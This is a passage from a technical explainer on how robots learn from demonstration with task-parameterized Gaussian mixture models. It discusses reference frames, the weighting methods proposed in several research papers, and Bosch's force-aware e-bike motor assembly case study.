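Changing only where the part lies in the three demonstrations resolves the conflict. In the next table, the worker's errors are still −1, 1 and 0 cm.

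| Part's positions (cm) | Variance relative to the bin | Variance relative to the part | Grasp for a part at 80 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 65.0 |
| 49, 50, 51 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 72.5 |
| 45, 50, 55 | 20.7 | 0.67 | 79.1 |
| 40, 50, 60 | 74 | 0.67 | 79.7 |

Moving the part 5 cm each way works almost as well as moving it 10 cm, but 1 cm is not enough because the shift is no larger than the worker's own errors.

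### Consistency as a sign of importance

TP-GMM is based on the assumption that whatever stays consistent across demonstrations is important. This is reliable only if the teacher varies everything except what matters. Calinon and colleagues recognised this in 2007. They used an expert teacher and observed that experts explore as much of the permitted variation as they can, while a naive user may repeat a task the same way each time. Most of the plant sorters in Sena and Howard's study taught like naive users in this sense, although they were experts at sorting plants.

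When a teacher has a habit, the model treats it as a requirement. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who always sets a can down with its label facing the user, which makes the label's direction a constraint. They see this as a possible advantage because it lets people convey preferences by demonstration. But if the person just happens to pick up cans that way, the robot will turn every can unnecessarily. A habit can also limit where the robot can work. The 2007 method first discarded directions in which the data barely varied, so if every demonstration kept the object in one plane, the robot could not handle an object above or below it.

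Genua and colleagues also measured how well consistency identifies constraints. Their method evaluates robots rather than controlling them. It learns from successful demonstrations which relations between objects stay constant at each stage of a task, then scores how precisely other robots preserve them. It counts a direction as constrained if the standard deviation along it is below 4 mm. Across seven simulated tasks with 30 demonstrations each, the method found the right number of constrained directions in 166 of 176 checks (94.3%).

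That result comes from conditions that suit the assumption. The demonstrations came from scripts that placed the objects at random and deliberately varied the movements through free space. The ground truth also counted a direction as constrained if the script held it fixed. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect what stayed constant, but not that it can distinguish what the task requires from what a demonstrator does out of habit.

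The score fell to 82.4% with five demonstrations, and few people who teach a robot by hand would give 30. An object can move in six independent directions, three of position and three of rotation, but five demonstrations can differ from their average in at most four. At least two directions therefore appear constant however the teacher varies the task, and the method marks them as constrained.

The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction, when something essential varies. Suppose the gripper must stay at least 5 cm above a sensor, and the worker passes over it at 6, 10 and 17 cm. The average height is 11 cm and the standard deviation is about 4.5 cm, so the model would treat a pass at 2 cm, about two standard deviations below the average, as unusual but acceptable, even though it breaks the rule. Minimum distances are prone to this error because a careful person leaves a generous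 and variable margin.

Inattention has the same effect, as with the laptop in the example from Merker and colleagues. When a feature has high variance, their method asks the teacher about it instead of treating it as optional. The threshold for high variance differs between features, so they simulate demonstrators who care about each feature and others who ignore it, and compare the real variance with both groups. But the method still treats low variance as a sign that the teacher paid attention. If a stop had kept the part in one place, the method would treat the distance to the bin as well taught and would not ask about it.

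Current advice on collecting data makes the right kind of variation harder to obtain. *TacMind* (2026) warns people recording demonstrations that large differences between trajectories can make the data ambiguous, and asks them for consistent, efficient motions. This advice is compatible with TP-GMM if operators move the objects between demonstrations but handle them the same way each time. The robot can then find the reference, but it will also learn whatever habits the operators share. If they also keep the layout the same, the robot can't find the reference.

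### Why ordinary regression fails far from the demonstrations

Engineers could also do without frames and fit an ordinary regression from the part's position to the robot's motion. Calinon compares TP-GMM with Gaussian process regression, which predicts a motion by combining the demonstrated ones, giving more weight to those from similar situations. With four demonstrations, the regression worked well for situations between the demonstrated ones. Far outside them, all the demonstrations lost their influence and the prediction moved towards an average motion.

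In the first part-and-bin example, a Gaussian process fitted to the grasps at 39, 51 and 60 cm predicts a grasp at about 51 cm when the part is at 80 cm, close to the average grasp of 50 cm. TP-GMM predicts 79.7 cm from the same data. The Gaussian process result assumes that a demonstration's influence fades over a length scale of 10 cm, with a signal variance of 74 and a noise variance of 0.67.

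Not every regression collapses. A straight line through the same three grasps predicts 81.5 cm, which is too far but much closer to the part. Calinon also tried a mixture model whose centres shift linearly with the situation, but it often failed to find the structure of the task, and its covariances couldn't adapt to the new situation.

TP-GMM has an advantage because its designers built in a geometric rule that a regression has to learn from examples: when an object moves or turns, a motion described relative to that object moves or turns with it. Calinon's comparison helps explain this advantage by showing the resulting paths for one task, but it gives no error rates and so little indication of the advantage's size. The advantage also disappears when the part never moves in the demonstrations. A Gaussian process then predicts a reach to 50 cm, and the data can't determine the slope of a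 straight-line fit.

Three demonstrations may be too few, even if they vary. In *Learning Task-Parameterized Skills from Few Demonstrations*, Zhu, Gienger and Kober (2022) trained a TP-GMM on three simulated demonstrations of moving from one U-shaped box to another. The boxes' shape restricted how the motion could start and end, and the model generalised poorly to three new positions of the target. They note that recording many different situations is often impractical in a factory or a home.

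They therefore let the model generate motions for random new situations, added these to the data and refitted it. They kept an addition only if the new model reproduced the human demonstrations more accurately. This reduced the error in the three new positions by about 12%. When they instead added random noise to the original demonstrations, the error increased by 18%. The largest reduction, 30%, came when they chose the additions by their effect on three further human demonstrations in the new positions. They measured the error on those same demonstrations, so the figure is probably optimistic.

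Generated data can improve a rough model, but it can't show which reference the motion should follow if the demonstrations left that open. If a model reaches for a point halfway between the part and where the part usually sits relative to the bin, the motions it generates will do the same.

### Which omissions the model can fill

TP-GMM can infer the *reference* if someone has supplied the right frame and the frames moved relative to one another during teaching. The second condition applies separately in each direction. If the parts used in teaching stop at different points along a conveyor but always lie against the same guide rail, the model will follow a new part along the belt, but across the belt it will average the positions predicted from the different frames.

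TP-GMM can also estimate *tolerance*, but its covariance measures how much the teacher varied, not how much variation the task allows. Delson could make a similar inference because he had ruled out cues that his sensors missed, but TP-GMM has no such safeguard. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes an operator who closes the gripper when a side view shows that it is in position. The only recorded camera looks from the front and can't see the object, so the recording contains no reason for the gripper to close at that moment. If the timing or position changes between demonstrations for such a hidden reason, TP-GMM will treat the operator's careful adjustment as tolerance.

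Force is another unmeasured quantity that the model cannot capture. Calinon and colleagues used a robot without force sensors and acknowledged assuming that motion was enough to describe their tasks. If a sensor measures force, an engineer can add it to the data as a further dimension. Stiffness derived from variance cannot replace this measurement, because it determines how the robot reacts to a push, not how hard it should press. This distinction matters in assembly work such as Bosch's.

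The model handles only a few *conditions*. The robot can follow an object that moves during the task, because the frames move too. In the 2007 experiments, the researchers taught each hand separately to pick up a piece of sugar, and the robot then used the hand whose motion would depart least from what it had learned. The version of TP-GMM that includes velocity and acceleration can store two alternative routes, but in Calinon's example it picks one at random. None of these choices depends on whether the previous step worked, so the model can't add a retry that the demonstrations left out.

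*Limits* are also out of reach, because a Gaussian makes distant positions less likely without excluding any of them.

Adding a frame to an obstacle may not stop the arm from hitting it either. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher can't easily pass an obstacle on the same side every time, and that mixed directions make the demonstrations ambiguous. If one Gaussian covers two demonstrations that pass on the left and two that pass on the right, its centre lies on the obstacle. More Gaussians may separate the two routes, but *VIDP* notes that TP-GMMs can't do this reliably when nearby motions run in opposite directions. An engineer has to add a separate collision check to keep the arm away from the obstacle in every case.

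## Choosing the frames the model may consider

A TP-GMM can weigh only the frames that someone gives it, so an engineer has to decide which objects might matter. For the conveyor job, a frame on the part and another on the bin seem obvious choices, but a real workbench also holds fixtures, trays and tools. In August 2026, *VIDP* still described task-parameterized models as starting from a set of candidate frames.

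### When the set of frames is wrong

If the engineer attaches a frame to the bin but forgets one for the part, the robot reaches for the average demonstrated position of 50 cm wherever the next part lies, even after the three varied demonstrations. The model also underestimates the worker's accuracy. Her grasps have a standard deviation of 8.6 cm relative to the bin, so the model treats the exact position of the grasp as hardly important.

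A redundant frame causes a different error. If the engineer puts one frame on the bin's rim and another on its base, the two always move together, and the model counts the same evidence twice. This does little harm if the part moved during teaching. But if a stop held the part at 50 cm every time, the model gives the bin twice the weight of the part, and the robot reaches for (50 + 50 + 80)/3 = 60 cm when the part is at 80 cm. Duplicating the part's frame would move the average toward the part, but it would also roughly halve the variance at the grasp without any new evidence.

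An irrelevant frame is attached to an object that doesn't affect the task, such as a toolbox that stood on the bench throughout the teaching. If someone later moves the toolbox 60 cm towards the bin, its frame predicts a grasp at −10 cm, on the far side of the bin. The table shows where the robot reaches for a part at 80 cm in each case.

| Frames in the model | Part at 40, 50 and 60 cm in teaching | Part always at 50 cm in teaching |
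|---|---|---|
| Part and bin | 79.7 cm | 65 cm |
| Bin only | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| Part, and bin twice | 79.5 cm | 60 cm |
| Part, bin and moved toolbox | 78.9 cm | 40 cm |
| Part only | 80 cm | 80 cm |

Varied demonstrations prevent most of the damage from extra frames, but the toolbox still shifts the grasp by 8 mm because its frame keeps a small weight. *The Art of Imitation* reports this effect in practice. Its models included a frame at the gripper's starting position. That frame stopped mattering once the gripper had lined up with the object, and keeping it reduced the success rate. Each extra frame also adds dimensions to the model, which makes it harder to fit from a few demonstrations.

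### Setting the weights and searching for frames

In 2017, Huang and colleagues proposed letting the teacher set how much each frame counts. The teacher gives frame *j* a confidence *cⱼ* between 0 and 1, and the method divides the frame's covariance by it. A low confidence increases the covariance, which lowers the frame's weight in the average.

In the example with the stop, the bin and the part have equal variances, which cancel out. With a confidence of 0.1 for the bin and 0.9 for the part, the robot reaches for

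(0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 80) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 77 cm.

This is much better than 65 cm, but still 3 cm short of the part. The teacher would have to set the bin's confidence at 0.01 and the part's at 0.99 to get a result within 3 mm of the part. Removing the bin's frame gives 80 cm.

The confidences can change during the motion, so the bin can count for little at the grasp and a lot at the release. Huang and colleagues tested them in a simulation of COMAN, a humanoid robot, using ten hand-guided reaching motions. When the model had two targets, changing the confidences moved the path from one towards the other, as intended. But a person who sets the bin's confidence to 0.1 for the grasp must already know that the bin is the wrong reference for that step.

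Huang and colleagues also optimised a frame's position and orientation, which matters when a task has several valid solutions. Their simulated robot had to reach a vertical pole, which it could touch at any height, so the target frame could lie anywhere along the pole. They scored each choice by how far the robot's joints had to move. Three hand-set frames scored 5.21, 5.87 and 5.70. A reinforcement learning algorithm then ran 500 trials with random changes to the frame, shifting every ten trials towards the lower-scoring ones, and found a frame that scored 3.26, 37% below the best hand-set one. The score does not measure how reliably the robot reached the pole.

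In a further test on the real robot, Huang and colleagues put an obstacle in its path and compared two costs using the same demonstrations. The arm hit the obstacle when the cost counted only joint movement, but went around it when they added a term for the distance to the obstacle's edges.

Their third proposal was to search for the frames themselves. They recorded eight demonstrations, each about ten seconds long, of picking up an object and releasing it elsewhere, and defined five candidate frames at the gripper's positions after 2, 4, 7, 9.5 and 10 seconds. For a new, simulated version of the task, the search first optimised the motion with each frame alone and kept the one with the lowest objective value, frame 2. It then paired frame 2 with each of the others, and frame 5 gave the best result.

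This procedure, called forward search, scales well. Choosing two frames out of twenty takes 39 optimisations, compared with 190 for trying every pair. It can miss two frames that are useful only together, and someone has to decide how many frames to allow.

The larger difficulty is Huang and colleagues' cost function, which added up joint movement, the gripper's distance from the pick-up point at 4 seconds, and its distance from the release point at 10 seconds. Frame 2, the candidate for 4 seconds, had its origin exactly at the new pick-up point, and frame 5, the candidate for 10 seconds, had its origin at the new release point. The search therefore recovered the two places that the researchers had already written into the cost function.

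They defend the approach by arguing that people usually understand a task's goals better than its frames. This is plausible for picking and placing, since "be at the part when the gripper closes" is easier to state than a set of weights. But that goal already names the part as the reference. Suppose an engineer runs the search on the conveyor job in which the stop always held the part. Her choice of cost function determines which frame the search selects. If the cost includes the distance to the part at the grasp, the search keeps the part's frame. If it counts only joint movement and the arm starts above the bin, the search selects the bin's frame, because reaching 50 cm takes less movement than reaching 80 cm.

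### Learning relevance from the demonstrations

Later researchers tried to obtain the weights without asking anyone. *Improving Task-Parameterised Movement Learning Generalisation with Frame-Weighted Trajectory Generation*, a 2019 paper by Sena, Michael and Howard, doubts that a novice could set confidences by hand and computes them from the spread of the demonstrations. At each moment, the weight of frame *j* is

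*αⱼ* = (1/|*Σⱼ*|)^*γ* / Σₖ (1/|*Σₖ*|)^*γ*,

where |*Σⱼ*| is the determinant of the covariance, a single number for the overall spread in that frame. With *γ* = 0 all frames get the same weight, and larger values favour the most consistent frame more strongly. The method picks the *γ* that best reproduces the demonstrations.

TP-GMM already favours consistent frames, so this weighting favours them a second time. In the first part-and-bin example, *γ* = 1 gives the bin a weight of 0.009, and the robot's error falls from 2.7 mm to less than 0.1 mm. In the example where the stop held the part, the two variances are equal, so the weights are equal for every value of *γ* and the robot still reaches for 65 cm.

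Sena, Michael and Howard applied the method to the 108 sets of demonstrations that the 36 plant sorters had recorded. It reduced the error in the gripper's position by about 30% compared with ordinary TP-GMM. When one person had demonstrated only the top and bottom of the tray, the weighting greatly improved the motions for the plants in between. They compared computed motions with the demonstrated grasps, so they measured accuracy but not how many plants a robot would pick. They also warn that a method that extrapolates this far could give a novice confidence in an unsuitable motion.

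Spread can mislead when there are few demonstrations, because some frame may look consistent by chance. Ramírez Montero, Franzese and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Reference Frame Skills from Demonstration with Task-Parameterized Gaussian Processes*, judge a frame by how well it predicts demonstrations its model was not trained on. A separate Gaussian process for each frame learns how the gripper moves relative to that frame. Another Gaussian process then learns how much each frame should count at each stage, by finding the weights that make the combined predictions match a second batch of demonstrations. If the gripper's motion relative to the toolbox was similar across the first batch only by chance, the toolbox's model would predict the second batch badly and receive little weight.

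Ramírez Montero and colleagues taught a Franka arm to move a milk carton to a shelf and tried it in ten new arrangements. It succeeded in 50% of them after four demonstrations, 70% after six, 80% after eight and 100% after ten. In the test set, ordinary TP-GMM came slightly closer to both the carton (4.4 cm against 4.7 cm) and the shelf position (1.0 cm against 1.3 cm). The new method followed the shape of the human's path better, deviating by 9.7 cm against 12.4 cm. They give no success rate for TP-GMM, so the experiment does not establish which method would put more cartons on the shelf.

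Their method still needs someone to specify the frames, which the robot located using printed markers on the carton and the shelf. It also needs varied demonstrations, and Ramírez Montero and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher may not know how to vary them. For example, if the stop holds the part in the same place in the bin in both batches, the model in the bin's frame and the model in the part's frame predict the second batch equally well.

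*Learning from Few Demonstrations with Frame-Weighted Motion Generation* (2023) also learns, by optimisation, weights that change as the task progresses. It describes its method as not limited to two frames, but Ramírez Montero and colleagues report that the method needs task-specific rules for more than two. It is therefore somewhat uncertain how well learned weighting works on a crowded workbench.

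### Fixing the decisive moments by hand

Researchers at the robot manufacturer KUKA and two universities took the opposite approach and built the user's knowledge into the model. In *Task-Parameterized Imitation Learning with Time-Sensitive Constraints*, Richter, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) address an industrial complaint that a motion averaged over demonstrations and frames may not arrive exactly where it should. The user specifies a pose relative to a frame and the time at which the robot must reach it. At that time, that frame has a weight of 1 and all others have 0. Between two such times, the weight shifts gradually from one frame to the next.

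For the conveyor job, the user could require the gripper to be at the part after 4 seconds and at the bin after 10. At 7 seconds, halfway between, the two frames would count equally. At 4 seconds, the robot would reach to exactly 80 cm, even if the part had never moved during teaching. The demonstrations would still determine the shape of the path between the two required poses.

Richter and colleagues taught a KUKA arm to take a chopping board from a rack, show it to a camera and slide it into a shelf. They used seven demonstrations and three frames, for the start, the camera pose and the shelf. The constrained motion reached all three poses. In a simpler test with four demonstrations, the unconstrained model stopped too far from the board to grasp it, while the constrained one succeeded. Richter and colleagues report individual runs without success rates, so the evidence for reliability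 is thin. The method guarantees only the poses that the user thought to fix, and it would enforce a wrong pose or time just as exactly as a right one.

### Finding candidate frames in images

All of these methods begin with a list of frames. *The Art of Imitation* (2024) partly automates making this list. It selects points on objects in the first camera image, either where a person clicks or within outlines that a segmentation program draws around them. A pretrained vision network then finds the same points in other images, and each point becomes a candidate frame.

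The method splits the demonstrations into separate skills wherever the arm nearly stops, then selects frames for each skill. It fits a separate model to each candidate frame and compares the models' precisions at every stage. A frame stays if its share of the total precision exceeds a set threshold at any stage of the skill. In one example, the task was to pick up a banana and put it in a bowl. The method kept the frames of the gripper and the banana for the first skill and those of the banana and the bowl for the second. It excluded the frame of a knife lying nearby.

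Selecting frames made a large difference in a simulated task of placing cups among clutter. With five demonstrations, the full method succeeded in 75% of attempts. Choosing one set of frames for the whole task reduced this to 10%, and keeping all the frames reduced it to 3%. The effect was smaller for opening a drawer, which involved only one object. The success rate there was 90% with selection and 62% without. These tests used the objects' true positions as candidates, so they show the value of selection but not whether the camera finds the right points.

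On a real Franka arm, with candidate frames from a wrist camera, the method succeeded in 92 to 100% of attempts across seven tasks. Plain TP-GMM succeeded in 0 to 68%, but part of that gap comes from splitting the task into skills. The candidate frames had a fixed orientation, which was enough for the tasks tested, but a part that can lie at any angle would need an additional method to estimate its orientation.

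Precision also cannot distinguish between the part and the bin in the case of the stop, because each would have half of the total precision. A threshold below one half would keep both, and one above it would keep neither.

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can contribute knowledge that the demonstrations lack. In *Keypoint Abstraction using Large Models for Object-Relative Imitation Learning* (2024), Fang, Huang and colleagues had such a model propose points relevant to the task and checked them against a handful of demonstrations. The robot then learned its motion relative to these points. *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation with VLM-Generated Iterative Keypoint Rewards* (2025) relies more on the model, which receives no demonstration of the motion. From a written task and an image with numbered points, the model identifies which object should move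 and writes code that positions that object relative to the ones that stay still.

Ding, Wang and Fitzgerald (2025), in *TReF-6*, combined the two sources of information and needed only one demonstration. They look for a point *p* that seems to have shaped the motion. If *xₜ* is the gripper's position at moment *t*, *aₜ* its acceleration and *T* the number of moments, the score of a point is

*S*(*p*) = −(1/*T*) Σₜ ‖(*p* − *xₜ*)/‖*p* − *xₜ*‖ − *aₜ*‖.

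A point scores well if the acceleration keeps pointing towards it. This works for a door, because a hand that swings a door at a steady speed accelerates towards the hinge. A straight reach is less informative, because every point further along the line lies in the same direction from the gripper and gets the same score, whether it belongs to the part or to something behind it.

To help resolve this, Ding and colleagues showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an image of the scene with the path drawn on it and asked what the task was. They then marked the point they had found and asked which visible feature it belonged to. A segmentation program located that feature, and the feature's surface set the frame's orientation. In a new scene, the robot looked for the same feature and repeated the motion relative to it.

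After one demonstration of each task, a Kinova arm succeeded in 66.7% of attempts at opening cabinets in new positions, and at the same rate when wiping tilted whiteboards. When it had grasped the wiper properly, it succeeded at wiping 85.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a version without the inferred frame. These percentages could come from as few as nine attempts. In a third task, hanging objects on a rod of a given colour, most failures came from confusing colours, which sent the arm to the wrong rod. Ding and colleagues used the vision programs without adapting them, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

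### What people still supply

The table compares what each method achieved and what someone had to provide for it. The researchers measured different things, so the results cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Demonstrations | What gives a frame its influence | Result | Still taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, forward search | 8 | A low cost | Chose 2 of 5 frames | Candidate frames, cost function, number of frames to keep |
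| Sena, Michael and Howard | 108 novice sets | Small spread | About 30% less position error | Frames, varied demonstrations |
| Ramírez Montero and colleagues | 4 to 10 | Prediction of new demonstrations | 50% to 100% success | Frames, markers, varied demonstrations |
| Richter and colleagues | 7 | Times set by the user | Reached all three poses | Frames, poses and times |
| *The Art of Imitation* | 5 | Share of precision above a threshold | 75% success with cups, 3% without selection | Clicked points or object outlines, threshold, varied demonstrations |
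| Ding and colleagues | 1 | Shape of the path, then a vision-language model | 66.7% success with cabinets | A single frame, a workable grasp, the model's knowledge of objects |

Automatic selection reduces the work. A teacher using the method in *The Art of Imitation* doesn't need to know what a covariance is, and nobody has to tell the robot to ignore the knife. When the bench is cluttered and the teacher moves things around, automatic selection probably chooses frames better than a novice would.

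The claim that it removes human judgment is harder to defend. Methods that rely on spread or prediction still need varied demonstrations, which few novices give unprompted. In these experiments, the researchers mostly arranged the variety themselves, using their own judgment about what might matter. Ramírez Montero and colleagues, for instance, varied the positions of both the carton and its place on the shelf.

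Vision-language models give a stronger reason to doubt that a person is needed, because they can help choose between rules that fit the demonstrations equally well. Training on huge numbers of images and texts gives a model some basis for inferring that a gripper closing on a part is meant to follow the part rather than stop 50 cm from a bin. For ordinary jobs, such a model should often identify the right rule from a single demonstration.

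In some factory jobs, the usual reference frame is also the wrong one. A worker may place a spacer at a set distance from the fixture, where a part happens to lie nearby. The recording would look the same as if the worker had placed the spacer relative to the part, and a model that relies on what people usually do would choose the part. This error is harder to notice than averaging two frames. A gripper sent to the average, 65 cm, closes on air, which a simple sensor can detect. A robot that has chosen the wrong object can complete the motion without a fault, as when Ding and colleagues' arm went to the wrong rod.

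A written instruction can prevent some of these errors. In *Vision-Language Grounded Task-Context-Aware Imitation Learning for Robotic Disassembly* (2026), vision-language models label the stages of recorded demonstrations and choose the next stage while the robot works. The operator names the target object in a command instead of having to attach a frame to it.

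## Bosch's e-bike motor assembly: when copying the motion misses the force

Factories use few industrial robots for assembly, and *Enabling Maintainablity of Robot Programs in Assembly* (2024) gives the difficulty of contact between parts as a key reason. When a worker pushes a circuit board onto its pins, her hand moves only a few millimetres, and a recording of that path leaves out how hard she pushes, which is the important part.

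Rozo, Kupcsik and colleagues (2023), in *The e-Bike Motor Assembly*, describe how researchers at Bosch taught a Franka arm four steps in building an electric bicycle motor. Bosch sold seven variants of the motor and regularly added new ones, so it wanted robots that operators could teach on site. The four steps need different kinds of contact:

- *Pressing the circuit board.* The robot presses a board, already in place, onto three pins. It has less than 2 mm of tolerance when moving between them. Too little force leaves the pins loose, and too much can damage the board.
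- *Mounting the gear.* The robot sets a gear on the motor, slides it along a channel in the casing and secures it with a light push.
- *Inserting the shaft.* The robot wiggles a shaft into a hole beneath the gear, with about 1 mm of tolerance, then pushes hard until it clicks.
- *Sliding the peg.* The robot places a hollow peg over the top of the shaft, again to within about 1 mm. It then slides the peg down and twists it gently until the teeth of the two parts match.

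An operator demonstrated each skill two to four times by guiding the arm by hand while a wrist sensor recorded forces. Because the sensor sits between the arm and the gripper, it avoids most of the distortion that hand guiding causes in force readings, as long as the operator holds the arm above the sensor.

### Turning a recorded push into a target position

Bosch's skill model is a TP-GMM that also learns how long each stage lasts and which stage tends to come next. Such a model normally learns positions, so the researchers converted each demonstration into a series of positions that also encode the force.

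They treated the gripper as if a spring and a damper connected it to a moving point, called the attractor. Le, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Forceful Manipulation Skills from Multi-modal Human Demonstrations*, an earlier Bosch paper on the method, compute the attractor's position *y* as

*y* = *x* + *K*⁻¹(*Dv* + *a* − *f*),

where *x*, *v* and *a* are the gripper's position, velocity and acceleration, *f* is the force that the part exerts on the gripper, *K* is the spring's stiffness and *D* is the damping. When the gripper is still and touches nothing, the attractor coincides with it. When the gripper pushes against something, the attractor lies beyond the surface.

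Suppose the operator holds the board down with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, and the spring's stiffness is 400 newtons per metre. The attractor then lies 20/400 = 0.05 m, or 5 cm, below the gripper. The robot's controller later pulls the gripper towards that point as a spring would. The board stops the gripper 5 cm short, so the gripper presses on it with about 20 newtons.

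A model that learns only the path has no such point below the board. If the board sinks 3 mm as it goes onto the pins, the path ends 3 mm below the height of an unseated board. With the same stiffness, the robot rests on the unseated board and presses with 400 × 0.003 = 1.2 newtons, which leaves the board loose even though the robot is almost in the right position.

A much stiffer arm, at 10,000 newtons per metre, would press with 30 newtons across the same 3 mm gap, but a board lying 1 mm too high would add another 10. At 400 newtons per metre, the same error adds only 0.4 newtons. *Compliance*, the inverse of stiffness, is how far an arm yields to a given force. A compliant arm with a distant target can hold a fairly steady force even when the part's position is slightly off.

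However, the recorded force does not determine the stiffness. An attractor 5 cm away at 400 newtons per metre and one 2 cm away at 1,000 both produce 20 newtons. They fit the demonstration equally well and produce different forces only when the board is higher or lower than it was in the demonstration. The Bosch method starts with a preset stiffness, computes the attractors and fits the skill model to them. It then searches for the stiffness at each stage that best explains the recorded motion and force. The results were plausible, with the arm becoming stiff against displacement when pushing in the shaft and stiff against rotation when twisting the peg.

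Without force measurements, someone has to supply the missing target in another way. In *ILoSA* (2021), a person corrects the robot as it moves. One task needs an attractor behind a board, a position the robot could not learn from the demonstrations.

### Choosing between variants of a skill

An operator may grasp a part from above in one demonstration and from the side in another. Averaging the two would produce a useless grasp, so the Bosch model stores them as separate branches of one skill. For each branch, it also learns how the objects and gripper were arranged before and after the skill, and how the skill changed that arrangement.

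These conditions let the robot choose branches that fit together. The model gives a link between two skills a high probability if the first usually leaves the objects arranged much as they are when the second usually begins. An algorithm then searches for the most probable chain from the present scene to the goal. *Learning and Sequencing of Object-Centric Manipulation Skills for Industrial Tasks* (Rozo, Guo and colleagues, 2020) explains why the search must include the goal. A method that picks the most likely stage at each moment might grasp a peg from the side because more demonstrations did so, even if the final position requires a grasp from above.

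In the motor assembly, the picking skill had three branches, and the robot chose one based on the part's position. The researchers also used the system to pack boxes, with five picking branches for different parts of the bin and three placing branches, including one that wiggled the last box into a tight space. Each placing branch needed at most three demonstrations. The robot chooses a branch based on where things are, so branching does not replace a missing retry.

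### Ten attempts at each step

The researchers compared the full system with three alternatives. The first was the 2020 skill model, which learns motion but ignores force. The second replayed a demonstration. For the third, an engineer tuned the path and stiffness by hand, but only for the shaft and the peg. The table shows successes out of ten attempts.

| Method | Press board | Mount gear | Insert shaft | Slide peg |
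|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-only model | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Replay | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Full system | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Manual programming | – | – | 9 | 9 |

Rozo and colleagues report that the first two methods often reached the right points without exerting the right force. On the circuit board, the robot touched the pins but did not push. Replay also copied the operator's shaky movements, which were often harmful when the parts fit so tightly.

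Replay succeeded in only 6 of 40 attempts even though the workpieces stayed in the same positions, the conditions that suit it best, so the parts' positions do not explain its failures. Le and colleagues, who first published the same scores, kept the positions fixed because they lacked a sufficiently accurate vision system. Replay did much better in the study by Vanc and colleagues, where the parts also stayed in place but most of the jobs depended less on force.

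Because the parts are kept still, this is a good test of force, but the success table does not measure how well the skills adapt to new positions. The 2023 system did, however, use a vision network to locate shafts and pegs lying freely on a loading platform.

Ten attempts are enough to distinguish 9 successes from 0, but not from 8. Nine successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to over 99%. The full system was therefore roughly as reliable as manual programming on two steps, and took minutes to set up instead of hours. Neither was nearly reliable enough for a production line. If the four steps succeeded independently at the measured rates, the robot would complete all of them on about 65% of motors.

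### What the engineers still supplied

Fitting each skill took less than 40 seconds, but people had made many of the important choices beforehand, as the table shows.

| Kind of omission | Learned from demonstrations | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | How much each frame counts at each stage | Two frames for each skill |
| Tolerance | Spread between demonstrations | Variation in the demonstrations |
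| Unseen quantities | Force and stiffness | Wrist sensor, initial stiffness, choice of skills that track force |
| Conditions | Which branch suits the scene | Order of skills, recovery behaviour |
| Limits | No explicit maximum force | Refinement score that penalises force |

The skills relied partly on the workstation to keep parts in known positions. The researchers defined the skill for picking up the shaft relative to two frames, the robot's starting pose and the shaft itself. For pressing the board, mounting the gear and inserting the shaft, they used the starting pose and a fixed frame for the whole workspace. None of these three skills had a frame on the motor, so they could not adjust if someone moved it. The robot also stood the shaft and peg up in a fixture before grasping them again for insertion, which replaced an uncertain position with a known one.

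A person specified the order of the steps. Rozo and colleagues argue that operators already define the sequence in many industrial processes, so there is little reason to discard that knowledge and learn it again. Engineers also wrote the recovery behaviours. For example, if the sensor readings differed greatly from the learned pattern, the robot could scan the workspace again and recalculate the remaining steps. It needed human help when it could not recognise the situation.

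The virtual spring does not limit the force. Suppose a misplaced part stops the gripper 10 cm above the board while the attractor moves to its final position 5 cm below it. The spring is then stretched 15 cm and pulls with 60 newtons, three times the intended force, unless a separate safeguard intervenes. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) finds a similar gap in newer learned insertion methods, which don't let users set a force limit for the robot to enforce.

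### Refining a skill after the demonstration

Copying a force accurately helps only if the operator applied the right one. Rozo and colleagues point out that operators may pay little attention to how hard they push. Someone sliding a peg down a shaft may watch the teeth line up while leaning on the arm. If she leans on it in both demonstrations, the model will include the extra force in the skill.

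The researchers therefore had the robot search for a gentler way to insert the peg. The robot varied the position it approached from and the stiffness of the virtual spring, and the researchers scored each attempt by the average contact force and the distance from the correct final pose. This score penalised unnecessary force, whereas the demonstrations had shown only an amount of force that worked.

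The search used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which settings to try next. It needs few attempts, but some will fail because the robot must also explore settings whose results are uncertain. The researchers added a classifier that steered the search towards settings likely to succeed. They do not report how far the force fell.

The same score could be harmful on the circuit board, where the robot has to push. If the penalty on force were too heavy, the best-scoring motion would repeat the original failure, touching the pins without pressing. The penalty for missing the final pose prevents this only if it is large enough and the sensors can distinguish a seated board from an unseated one. An engineer therefore has to know which forces the step requires and which are unnecessary.

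For the shaft, the problem was position. The robot tried small random offsets around the hole until an insertion worked, which it detected from the height of its gripper. Each series of attempts paired the forces it had measured with the correct position. A neural network trained on these pairs then used the contact forces to estimate how far the robot was from the hole. The data didn't need to be labeled by hand, but a person still had to choose gripper height as the sign of success.

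It is unclear how much refinement contributed to the scores in the table. Both the shaft and peg skills needed a small shift in the object's assumed position to compensate for inaccurate control. In 2021, Le and colleagues described this shift as manual. The 2023 paper reports identical scores but attributes the shift to the refinement methods, and it does not compare results with and without them.

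### The case for structure

Rozo and colleagues argue for separate modules rather than a single neural network trained to turn camera images directly into robot commands, an approach known as end-to-end learning. With separate modules, an engineer can inspect the planned path before the robot moves, see which stage of the skill each part of the path belongs to, and test the controller without retraining the vision system. They consider the modular design easier to explain and debug than one large network.

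This argument is a good one for a factory, where someone has to find out why the ninth board came out loose. It is less persuasive about performance, because none of the alternatives tested was an end-to-end policy.

The system scans the workspace and then assumes that the objects stay still while the skill runs. If a part slides in the gripper, the robot does not register its new position. Choosing branches also becomes slow as skills are chained, because the number of combinations multiplies. Three skills with five branches each give 125 possible chains. The researchers acknowledge that their method is too slow to replan in real time, and suggest splitting long sequences or discarding unlikely branches early.

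### Force-sensitive assembly since 2023

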